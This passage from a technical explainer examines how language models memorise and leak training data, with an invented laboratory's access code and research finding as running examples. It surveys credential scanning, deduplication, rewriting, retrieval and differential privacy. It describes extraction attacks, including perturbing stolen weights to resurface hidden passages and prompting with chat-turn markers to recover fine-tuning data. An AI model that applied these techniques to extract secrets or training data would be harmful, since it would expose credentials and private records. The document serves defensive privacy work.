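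Duan and colleagues suspected that these passages had been in the weights all along and that further training affected them like random noise. To test this, they made 200 copies of the step-10,000 checkpoint, added a small random number to every weight in each copy, and kept the continuation closest to the true text. The noise brought back passages that had resurfaced later in training, but not passages that the model had never memorised or had not yet been trained on. They also sampled 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness, which did not reliably recover the hidden text.

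The unaltered model already assigned the hidden passages a much higher probability than it assigned to passages it had not memorised. Calculating that probability is therefore a better check for memorisation than asking the model for the text.

The models had probably seen some of these passages more than once, though. The published examples include a website disclaimer and an automated chat message, and an earlier version of the paper, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), includes a Creative Commons licence notice. Such texts exist online in many slightly different forms. The 30-token filter would miss some of these variants, as well as any copies from before the period under study.

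*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models often only appear to memorise text after a single exposure, for instance because the text follows a pattern that the model can continue. When researchers inserted sequences once into the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, its recall of them peaked at about 12 tokens. Each training step contained 128 sequences, and the researchers expected less memorisation with the larger steps used in real pre-training. Twelve tokens is a very small part of a document, but the laboratory's access code is only six tokens long.

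Models sometimes reproduce text that occurs only once in their training data. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), an open model called Comma, generating text without a prompt, produced 1,767 outputs that each copied at least 50 tokens from its training data. In 18% of them, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied passage occurred only once in the data, and in 40% they occurred at least 100 times. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that memorisation of rarely seen sequences grows faster with model size and training time than other kinds of memorisation. The risk from secrets that occur only once may therefore be greater in the laboratory's model than in the small models researchers have tested.

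If the access code appears in one session, the model will probably not memorise it, but a failed attempt to extract the code is only weak evidence that it hasn't. The laboratory should calculate the probability the model assigns to the code, and do so again after any later training. A thief with the weights could also try adding noise to them. Duan and colleagues knew the true text, so they could pick the best of 200 attempts. A thief would not know which attempt was right, but would have only 200 candidates to try instead of a million possible codes.

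### How much a model can store

A model's storage capacity limits how much it can memorise. Morris and colleagues obtained their figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the strings. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at a level roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Doubling the number of bits per weight raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

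Applied to the laboratory's model, the figure gives

100 × 10⁹ parameters × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 45 gigabytes

3.6 × 10¹¹ bits / 10¹² tokens = 0.36 bits per token

At that average, the six digits of the access code would get about 2 bits of storage in total, a tenth of the 20 they need. But training does not divide capacity equally. Predictable tokens need almost no storage, leaving more for others, and repetition makes a particular string more likely to be stored. The limit rules out memorising the whole dataset, but the 45 gigabytes could hold 18 billion six-digit codes, so there is room for any particular record.

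Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text with all duplicates removed. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. This is reassuring about a typical record in a dataset without copies, but it doesn't apply to a password that occurs 160 times.

The 45-gigabyte figure is uncertain. The largest model in the random-string tests had 20 million parameters, and the laboratory's model is 5,000 times larger. Other measurements give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, which would put the laboratory's total at about 25 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, which would put it at about 10 gigabytes.

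Models also need many repetitions to fill their capacity. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a model had filled only about 55% of its capacity after about 256 passes through 8 million strings. The laboratory's model would train on most records once, and its weights already hold what it learned in pre-training, so it would probably store far less than 45 gigabytes of internal data.

Many companies fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Even an adapter can store secrets. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per adapter parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an adapter with 100 million parameters could store ten million six-digit codes. Google's engineers judged adapters too small to absorb a trillion tokens of company knowledge, but an adapter could still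 leak a password.

### Copies in code and research sessions

Models memorise code, conversations and emails more easily than ordinary web text. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model for one pass over a million short sequences from each of their datasets. It memorised 0.015% of the web text, 2.56% of the code, 4.09% of the chatbot conversations and 4.59% of the Enron emails. These figures exclude text that the model could complete before fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorisation in conversations and emails to templates and repeated text, which are also common in internal data.

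They also compared memorised passages with others that were equally easy for the model to learn. The memorised ones overlapped far more with the rest of the dataset. In one group of code passages, eight-token sequences from a memorised passage occurred a median of 13,000 times elsewhere, compared with 298 times for sequences from the other passages.

Such overlap arises in configuration files, for example, because developers often start a project by copying an earlier project's configuration and changing a few lines. Suppose the laboratory's engineers copied a file containing the access code into 160 projects, changing the project's name each time. A search for identical files would find no duplicates, but the code would appear in the training data 160 times, after almost the same words each time.

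Repetitions are harder to count in research sessions. Suppose an agent opens the configuration file 30 times in one session. At the first reading, the model gives each of the code's six digits a probability of 0.1, so the training penalty for the code is 6 × 2.3 = 13.8. At later readings, the model can copy the digits from earlier in the session. If it gives each digit a probability of 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.06, and the extra readings do little to make the model memorise the code.

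That changes if the session is too long to fit into one training sequence. Suppose the training software cuts it into 30 pieces, each with one reading of the file. The model can't use the copies in earlier pieces, so it initially incurs the full penalty in every piece, as if the code came from 30 separate documents. Thirty short sessions on the same project would have the same effect. The laboratory should therefore count the training sequences in which a secret appears, not the number of times an agent read it. This reasoning extends fine-tuning results from Schwarzschild and colleagues, so the laboratory would need to check it with canaries in its own sessions.

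The copies of the laboratory's finding about training will probably differ in wording, but rewording does not prevent memorisation. Wei and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on identical copies of biographies and another on paraphrases. When there were many copies, the model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details when given only a name. A finding that staff have explained in many ways may therefore be easier to extract with an ordinary question than one they have copied word for word.

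### Differences between training stages

The mid-training dataset is so large that the model may train on it only once. In that case, repetition comes mainly from copies within the data.

Supervised fine-tuning often computes the penalty only on the example answers, so it does not directly train the model to predict a password in the question. But developers may repeat the examples on purpose. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for long worked solutions, many passes over a few examples can improve a model more than one pass over many. After a single pass, even models trained on 51,200 different examples did not reliably end their answers. As repetition improved the models, they also memorised more of the training set.

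Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation, to make it write text in the style of its fine-tuning data. Across a million outputs, the closest matches were to fine-tuning examples that resembled material from earlier training stages, and to problems that appeared in several versions.

They then used about 930,000 of these outputs to fine-tune a smaller model. On most of eight benchmarks, it performed about as well as a model trained on the original examples, but it scored 0.50 on following instructions, compared with 0.66 for the other model. The same approach worked for reinforcement learning, where training on 57,000 extracted mathematics problems gave results comparable to training on the original ones.

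The extracted datasets may not have consisted of memorised records. Barbero and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5, to filter and process the outputs, and new problems of the same type might have trained a model equally well. A company could still suffer a similar loss, because a competitor would gain the benefit of the dataset without recovering any record exactly. The method requires control over the conversation markers, which users of open models have but customers of commercial services usually do not.

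DeepSeek-V3.1 also leaked more Enron addresses after reinforcement learning when Zhang and Mireshghallah asked it for any addresses rather than a particular person's. It listed 50 real addresses before the training and 83 afterwards. An estimate made after mid-training may therefore be too low by the time the model is ready for use.

The experiments on these three stages used different models, data and tests, so they do not show which stage is the most dangerous. A company could find out by placing canaries equally often in each stage.

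### Ranking records before training

Developers have long hoped to predict what a large model will memorise from a trial run that uses little compute. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried this for pre-training, using smaller models and partly trained ones. According to Borkar and colleagues, the results showed that reliable predictions are hard to make.

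The paper's own method for fine-tuning is more successful. It involves fine-tuning a model once on sample data and recording which passages the model memorises. A classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, is then trained to recognise those passages from measurements taken before fine-tuning. The most useful measurements are how poorly the model predicts a passage and how far its error falls after one training step on that passage alone. Given a memorised and an unmemorised passage, the classifier scored the memorised one higher at least 90% of the time in most tests.

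The classifier saves less work on code than on web text. Checking the 1% of passages with the highest scores would find at least 92% of the memorised web text but only 27% to 33% of the memorised code. For code, checking the top 10% would find 71% to 86%. In the laboratory's dataset, 10% is 100 billion tokens, which only software could check. Calculating every clue the classifier uses would take more compute than the training run, because it requires a separate training step on each passage. Measuring only how well the model predicts each passage would take about a third as much compute as training, but would be somewhat less accurate.

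If a small trial model reproduces the access code, the full model will probably do so too, but if the trial model does not, the full model may still memorise it. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same data, the model with 14 billion parameters memorised 93% to 95% of what the one with 0.5 billion had memorised, along with many other passages. The share of memorised passages grew with the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83. If that trend continued, a model with 100 billion parameters would memorise between 2 and 5 times as many passages as one with 14 billion.

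The classifier predicts exact copying of 50 tokens, so it could miss a six-digit code in an otherwise unmemorised file, or a finding the model can paraphrase but not reproduce word for word. It also can't distinguish a secret from a licence notice. The laboratory would have to combine the classifier's scores with the inventory's labels, and treat the records that would do the most harm if extracted as at risk even when their scores are low.

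## Cleaning code and session records before training

A company that knows which records are at risk can remove or alter them before training. The fastest steps should come first, so that the slower ones have less text to process. The company drops whole sources, scans the rest for credentials and cancels those it finds. It then removes personal data and repeated text, and may rewrite what remains.

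### Excluding whole sources

The simplest rule is to leave out any source that some of the model's intended users are not allowed to read. Suppose 5,000 people will use the laboratory's model, but only 40 of them are allowed to open the folder of unreleased results. Training on that folder would give the other 4,960 a chance to recover its contents. Leaving out the whole folder removes every kind of secret in it, including the finding about training, without anyone having to judge individual passages.

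Excluding a restricted source from the training data does not remove copies of its text stored elsewhere. When an agent opens a restricted file, the file's text enters the record of the research session, which the laboratory may store under a looser access level. The laboratory should therefore give each session record the strictest access level of any file the agent opened. Staff can check for missed copies by searching the remaining data for distinctive strings from the excluded files, such as project names.

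Under this rule, one restricted file can disqualify a long and useful session. Removing only the file's text would keep the rest of the session, but the agent's later notes may repeat what it read.

### Scanning for credentials

Many credentials have a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of random characters. Scanners search for these forms, and some also test whether a credential still works. Truffle Security, which sells such scanners, used its own to search every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The search found 221,303 different working credentials in 187 million files totalling 7.6 petabytes (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*).

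Truffle Security tried each credential on the service that had issued it, and counted it as live if the service accepted it. For example, the company asked Amazon to identify the owner of each Amazon cloud key, and tried to connect to databases with the logins it had found. It says it read no stored data beyond measurements such as a database's size. The company benefits from alarming results, but this is a strict test, and the count leaves out expired credentials and any in a form the scanner doesn't recognise.

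The scan measured only what was in the datasets, so it doesn't show that any model memorised these credentials. It does show how credentials get into conversation records. A user pasted a key for the blockchain service Infura into ChatGPT, and a public collection of chatbot conversations included it. Other datasets copied that collection, and the key ended up in 1,131 of them.

Scanners can miss a credential because of the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes a test that varied only the character immediately after a credential. The scanner Gitleaks missed the credential when it was followed by 8 of the 16 characters that commonly appear there in source code. Another scanner, TruffleHog, found 67% of credentials that stood alone in a file, but 83% when the file also held the companion secret, such as the second half of a key pair.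 The laboratory should therefore scan whole sessions before cutting them into training sequences, because cutting could separate the two halves.

Detection can be much worse in code that a build tool has compressed for web browsers. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which presents a competing scanner, reports that one existing tool, Titus, found only 20.6% of 194 credentials in live web applications.

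Research sessions are also difficult to scan. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. A skill may contain credentials in its plain-language instructions or print them as output, which the agent then reads. According to the paper, existing detectors cover neither route.

The laboratory's access code is a secret with no recognisable form, so a scanner would have to flag every six-digit number to catch it. However, the laboratory knows the code and can search for it. If one token in 10,000 begins a random six-digit number, the trillion tokens would contain 100 million such numbers, and about 100 of them would match the code by chance. Masking those along with the real copies would do almost no damage to the training data.

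Secret scanners often raise false alarms. In *Argus* (2025), TruffleHog raised 370 on ten popular code repositories, and Gitleaks raised 635. A language model can sort real secrets from harmless strings. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did this almost perfectly on 3,000 candidates, half of them real. But pattern matching had selected the candidates, so the model could not find any secrets the patterns had missed. A company cleaning training data can tolerate more false alarms than a developer can, because it only has to mask each flagged string.

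Masking only some copies of a credential may be worse than masking none. In the email experiment described earlier, models memorised a code much more readily when it was blacked out in the prompt but still present in the answer. A scanner could create the same situation by masking a password where an agent reads it and missing it where the agent types it. Once a scanner finds a credential, the laboratory should search for the same value everywhere and mask every copy.

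To measure how much the scan misses, staff can plant invented credentials in a sample of sessions and count how many the scanner finds.

### Revoking the credentials found

Masking keeps a credential out of the model, but the original may remain in backups and other datasets. Revoking the credential makes every copy useless, including any the scan missed.

Owners often fail to do this, even for credentials that are already public. In August 2026 Truffle Security retested 10,616 Amazon keys that had leaked over the previous four years and found that 88% still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*). The median age of the working keys was five years. The company also scanned 224 million public code repositories collected for AI training and found 543,699 working credentials, half of which had been exposed for more than 784 days (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials.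 Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). GitHub, which hosts the repositories, blocks uploads of many credentials by default, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of types it doesn't block by default.

A company has more control over its own credentials, and can test each one again after revoking it. The laboratory should change its access code after finalising the training data, because a new code introduced earlier may also end up in the data.

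### Removing personal data

According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), developers usually mask personal data in code by labelling it in a sample, training a detector on that sample, and running the detector on the whole dataset. Detectors that use language models are too slow for very large datasets, so many developers rely on pattern matching instead.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used improved patterns to search the Pile, a public dataset of 383 billion tokens, and checked 1,750 matches by hand. They then gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens that preceded each genuine item, and counted how often the model produced the item exactly.

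| Type | Matches in the Pile | Estimated share that is genuine | Genuine items the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 77% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 57% | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers | 1.3 million | 22% | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with country code | 0.2 million | 17% | 4.9% |

Code produces many of the false matches. The number 2147483647, the largest value a common type of integer can hold, looks like a Dallas phone number. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how much personal data the patterns missed. A company can measure that only by having people read a random sample of the cleaned text.

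Models also learn some types of personal data in code more readily than others. In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on public Java files containing names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords and keys. They recorded the average probability that each model gave to the correct text over ten passes through the data. Fewer than 1% of IP addresses had an average probability below 0.1, compared with at least 66% of keys. Nearly half of the usernames and passwords were also hard to learn. When the researchers supplied the surrounding code, the models leaked easily learned items more often than hard ones.

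Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness, since keys and passwords have little structure to learn. An IP address has a regular format, so a model may guess part of one without having memorised it. The files also came from a dataset widely used to train code models, so the models may have seen some of them before. The results are therefore a poor reason to leave keys in the data, especially as about 13% of the keys were very easy to learn.

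The same researchers found that common detection tools worked badly on code. On 1,000 Java files, TruffleHog reported five matches, none of them a real secret. Presidio, a Microsoft tool designed for ordinary text, reported 38,230. For every type of data except email addresses, fewer than 10% of the matches the researchers checked were correct.

Removing some personal data can change which of the remaining items a model reveals. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned small models on text in which each Enron email address appeared once. When they removed some addresses and trained again, the new model revealed others that the old one had not.

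The researchers also found 177 addresses that became extractable only after the model trained on later text that overlapped with them, such as other addresses with the same first name. When they deleted the overlapping text and repeated that part of the training, only 10 of the 177 were still extractable. A company should therefore clean the data for later training stages as carefully as the data that contains the secret, and repeat its leakage tests after each change.

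Replacing names with pseudonyms can also leave people identifiable. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations under random usernames into their models' training data. Given a description of one of the speakers and ten possible usernames, their best model picked the right one 34% of the time for conversations that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for random guessing. A colleague who knows an engineer's projects and habits might identify the engineer's pseudonym in the same way.

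According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company unlinks consumers' conversations from their user IDs before training on them and uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". The page gives no figures for how much these tools miss, and it covers customers' conversations and coding sessions rather than employees' work.

### Deduplication

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so removing copies also reduces the risk from secrets that the earlier steps missed. One exact-matching method, described in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), sorts every position in the dataset by the text that follows it, which brings repeated passages together, and then deletes repeats of at least 50 tokens.

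Near-duplicate matching finds documents that are mostly the same. A program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of tokens and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

J = runs found in both documents / different runs found in either document

Comparing every pair of documents this way would take too long. A method called MinHash gives each run a pseudorandom number and keeps the lowest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with a few hundred different numberings lets the program estimate the similarity without comparing the full texts.

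Both methods could miss the 160 configuration files that contain the laboratory's access code and differ only in the project's name. Suppose each file is 204 tokens long, and its one-token project name appears in six evenly spaced places. No unchanged passage is as long as 50 tokens, so the exact search finds nothing. For near-duplicate matching, each file has 200 runs of five tokens, and the six names affect 30 of them. Two files therefore have a similarity of

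170 / (170 + 30 + 30) = 0.74

With a threshold of 0.8, the program would keep all 160 copies. A threshold of 0.7 would catch them but also delete more files that only look alike. The laboratory can check the result by counting the remaining copies of the access code.

The best-known measurements of deduplication's effect are now dated, and come from models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4, a public collection of web text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compared models trained on the original collection and on deduplicated versions. Without a prompt, the models trained on deduplicated text produced about a tenth as much memorised text. When the prompts came from duplicated training text, about 35% of the output was memorised without deduplication, compared with about 5% after exact deduplication and 3% after near-duplicate removal.

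A year later, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reported a smaller effect from a different test. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, exact deduplication reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. The paper suggests that any method fast enough for such large datasets will miss some copies.

Near-copies that remain after cleaning still matter because they contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies do, according to the summary of *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* in *Merlin* (2026).

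### Why a research finding escapes these filters

The laboratory's finding about training would pass through every step so far unless it was in an excluded source. It has no fixed form and contains no personal data, and deduplication won't remove explanations of it that are worded differently.

A finding may be spread across several records rather than stated in a sentence. Suppose a laboratory finds that a learning rate of 0.0031 works unusually well. A code file contains the number, a results file shows that the run using it beat the others, and a discussion records the decision to use it from then on. Each passage looks routine. If the laboratory deleted the discussion, a model could still learn the setting from the code and its advantage from the results.

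Researchers could list their most valuable findings and have a language model search the data for related passages. That list would be very sensitive, and it would leave out findings whose value nobody had yet recognised. Excluding the whole project is more reliable but removes more data. To check whether the cleaning missed anything, the laboratory can train a small model on the cleaned data and question it about the findings, though a wrong answer would be only weak evidence that the cleaning worked.

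### Rewriting and summarising

A language model can rewrite each record before training. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested whether this removes a secret or only changes the words around it. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 canaries, each with an invented drug name as its secret and each appearing between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two open models, with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. They measured the probability each model assigned to the secret, both after the original text and in answer to a question about the patient.

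Software that masked names and addresses left the drug names in place, and models trained on the masked records leaked about as much as models trained on the originals. Plain paraphrasing also did badly, because the rewriting model had instructions to preserve every medical fact and therefore kept the drug names. Wei and colleagues similarly found that models can learn personal details from paraphrased biographies.

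A different instruction, to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one, worked much better. In the published example, the rewriting model changed the invented drug "Mabsartinib" to imatinib, a real medicine, and gave the patient a new name and address. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the trained models assigned low probability to the secrets even after 64 copies. They predicted unseen records only slightly worse than models trained on the originals.

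Summarising each record and then expanding the summary did not consistently improve privacy, and the resulting models usually predicted medical records no better or slightly worse. More capable rewriting models generally left less information that could leak.

Zhao and colleagues also had a language model compare the original records with the rewritten ones. Its privacy scores ranked the datasets in nearly the same order as the leakage tests on the trained models, with a correlation of 0.89. A company could use such scores to reject a bad rewrite before training on it. The model's quality scores were misleading, since datasets with higher scores tended to produce less capable models.

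The drug names were easy to give up because the models didn't need them to predict other patients' records. The laboratory's finding is harder to give up because it is both the secret and part of what makes the session useful. A rewriting model that changed 0.0031 to 0.002 would hide the number but also teach the trained model a worse setting. In other code, an invented value could break the program.

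Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. If the laboratory uses a rewriting model with 20 billion parameters, and each token takes two operations per parameter, reading and rewriting a trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on them takes about 6 × 10²³, so rewriting would add at least 13%. If the rewriting model missed 5% of the 160 copies of the access code, eight would remain.

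Rewriting of this kind does not guarantee a limit on what a model could still learn. Gong's *PrivCode* presents a method for generating synthetic code under differential privacy, which does set a mathematical limit.

### Retrieval instead of training

Some cleaning has little or no effect on how useful the model is. Nobody needs the model to produce a working password, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* cites evidence that deduplication saves computing power without making models worse. Excluding projects reduces the model's usefulness more, because it learns nothing from them.

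Google's trial suggests that much of the benefit of internal data doesn't depend on its most secret parts. Kini and colleagues found that ordinary Gemini needed significantly more turns than the internal model to get Google's build rules and imports right. Such conventions recur throughout a codebase, so a model could learn them even if the company excluded its most restricted projects. But Kini and colleagues don't report how much each kind of data contributed, so the effect of leaving one out is unknown.

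Material excluded from training can still be available through retrieval. A search tool checks what the user may read, finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The 40 researchers with access to the unreleased results could ask the model about them, while the other 4,960 users would get nothing from that folder.

The drawback is that the model can use only what the search finds. An engineer who doesn't know about the finding may never ask for it, whereas a model trained on it might apply it unprompted. Kini and colleagues say that results depend on the quality of the search and on how the software arranges the retrieved text in the prompt, though their trial did not compare retrieval with training.

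The laboratory could reasonably train the model on code that all its engineers may read, and use retrieval for everything else. Credentials belong in neither the training data nor the retrieval system, since a password manager can supply them to a program without showing them to the model. The laboratory also has to control the records that retrieval creates. When the search tool adds a restricted document to a prompt, the text becomes part of the research session, and if that session goes into the next training dataset, the document can enter the weights.

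## Training with a mathematical limit on leakage

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits what a model can reveal about any one record, including sensitive records that cleaning missed because nobody recognised them as sensitive. The limit comes from a mathematical proof about the training procedure, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The strength of the limit depends on what counts as one record and on how many records contain the same secret.

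### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the laboratory could train its model twice, once on all its data and once with a single record blanked out. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the two runs to have nearly the same chance of producing any particular result:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record. S is any set of outcomes, such as all the models from which a given attack would recover the access code. The inequality must hold for every such pair and every S, so it limits leakage through paraphrases as well as exact copies.

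Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can raise the probability of an outcome. If ε is 0, the record has no effect. If ε is 2, the record can multiply the probability by at most e², or about 7.4. Delta (δ) is an extra allowance, roughly the chance that the limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one record in full, picked at random from a thousand, would satisfy the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000.

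The protected unit is whatever the formula treats as one record, which could be a run of tokens, a file or everything that one employee wrote. The same ε gives much more protection if the unit is a whole project than if it is a paragraph, so anyone judging a claim of differential privacy needs to know the unit as well as ε and δ. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out how to assess such claims.

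The guarantee applies to the weights themselves, and so to anything a person does with them later, including a thief's attempts to extract data.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

Ordinary training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how changing each weight would affect the penalty, and averages it over a batch of examples. The usual private version is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues at the software company JetBrains describe how DP-SGD changes each training step.

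The program calculates a separate gradient for each example and measures its length. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, the program scales the gradient down:

clipped gradient = gradient / max(1, length / C)

In a model with two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to a maximum length of C = 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). A record that the model predicts badly, such as a random code, tends to have a long gradient, and clipping removes the extra influence that length would give it.

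The program then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. The program divides the noisy total by the batch size and uses the result to update the weights.

The noise hides what is particular to one example but not what many examples share. Suppose C is 1 and σ is 0.6. One example can move the total by at most 1, and the noise in the same direction is typically about 0.6, so an observer can't reliably tell whether the example was in the batch. If 10,000 examples in the batch follow the same coding convention and push the weights the same way, they can move the total by up to 10,000, and the noise barely affects a change that large.

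Every step still leaks a little information. A program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over the whole run, using the noise multiplier, the number of steps and the chance that any given record is in a batch. Choosing batches at random reduces the privacy loss, because an observer doesn't know which steps used a particular record. More steps increase it, so a developer who reaches the planned ε has to stop training or accept a weaker guarantee.

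### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, using 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web documents, code and scientific articles. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start at the time of its release. The guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can hold several short documents, and a long document can fill several sequences.

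Sinha and colleagues trained from scratch because private fine-tuning does not protect the data used before it. If ordinary pre-training has already put a password into the weights, later private training doesn't remove it. Likewise, if the invented laboratory trained privately on its trillion tokens and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on employees' conversations, the guarantee would not cover those conversations.

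To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They found no exact matches and no near-matches, which they defined as text within a 10% edit distance. Every earlier and later Gemma model they tested, all trained without differential privacy, had memorised some text.

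Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. The objection is reasonable because a million samples of 100 tokens cover less than a hundred-thousandth of the training data, so few of them would come from the most heavily repeated passages. The test was also unsuited to detecting short secrets, since a model could have memorised a six-digit code and still fail to reproduce the 50 tokens around it.

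Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 52% on easy school science questions, compared with 71% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 51% for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. On trivia questions, which depend on remembered facts, VaultGemma scored 11%, Gemma 3 scored 40% and GPT-2 scored 6%.

Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), helps to separate the causes. They asked several models to write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and had a program check each claim against the real article. It supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 50.3% of those from a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. That Gemma 2 model has twice as many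 parameters as VaultGemma, but Gemma 3's similar result suggests that size is not the main reason for the difference.

### What happens when a secret is repeated

Suppose the laboratory trained its model with VaultGemma's ε, δ and protected unit, and only one sequence contained the access code. A blind guess would succeed once in a million. For someone attacking the model, the guarantee limits the probability to

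e² × 10⁻⁶ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁶

or about 7 in a million, even if the attacker has the weights.

If several sequences contain the code, the calculation has to remove them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of e², so k sequences can change it by a factor of e²ᵏ.

| Sequences containing the code | Largest possible increase | Limit on an attacker's chance of success |
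|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 7.4 times | About 7 in a million |
| 3 | 403 times | About 4 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 22,026 times | About 2 in 100 |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | No limit |

For seven sequences, the formula gives a number above 1, which is not a useful limit because no probability can exceed 1. Delta also grows with repetition, but with VaultGemma's value it is still only about 2 in 100,000 at seven sequences, which is negligible here.

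A training set can realistically contain seven copies of a document. Developers often include good documents more than once, and Sinha and colleagues report that a document could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, though it usually appeared fewer than three times. They count each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit in their guarantee.

The guarantee weakens this fast because clipping limits each copy separately, while the amount of noise stays the same. If 160 configuration files contain the code, their clipped gradients can together move the weights up to 160 times as far as the gradient from one file could. The training program cannot distinguish a password that appears in 160 files from a coding convention that appears just as often, and the purpose of training on these files is to learn such conventions.

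Removing most copies may not be enough. In the earlier example of an imperfect rewriting model, eight of the 160 copies survived, which is still too many for training at ε = 2 to guarantee any limit on leakage. If all 160 remained, the laboratory would need an ε of about 0.06 to keep an attacker's chance below 1%. Deduplication and private training therefore work best together, but the laboratory can rely on the combination only if it knows roughly how many copies deduplication missed.

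Copies within one sequence count only once. If an agent reads the configuration file five times within 1,024 tokens, the limit remains 7 in a million. But if the training software cuts a long research session into 30 sequences that each contain the code, there is no limit.

The laboratory could instead treat each project as one protected unit and clip the combined gradient of all its files. Any number of copies inside a project would then count as one. But a company with 10,000 projects would have only 10,000 units, while VaultGemma's training averaged out the noise over about 518,000 units in every step. With so few units, the noise would obscure much of what the model was meant to learn. Protecting whole projects also wouldn't help with a code that engineers had copied into 160 different projects.

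These limits are upper bounds on leakage. A calculation that uses the details of a training run might give lower bounds than one that uses only ε and δ, and tests find much less leakage than the bounds allow. Gong's *PrivCode*, the method for generating synthetic code mentioned earlier, was tested by training at ε = 4 with canaries repeated up to 100 times. The formula gives no limit for that many copies, yet none of the canaries appeared in the trained models' output. A company that relies on such a result has evidence from a test rather than a proof, though it can strengthen that evidence by testing with its own canaries.

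### Private fine-tuning on code

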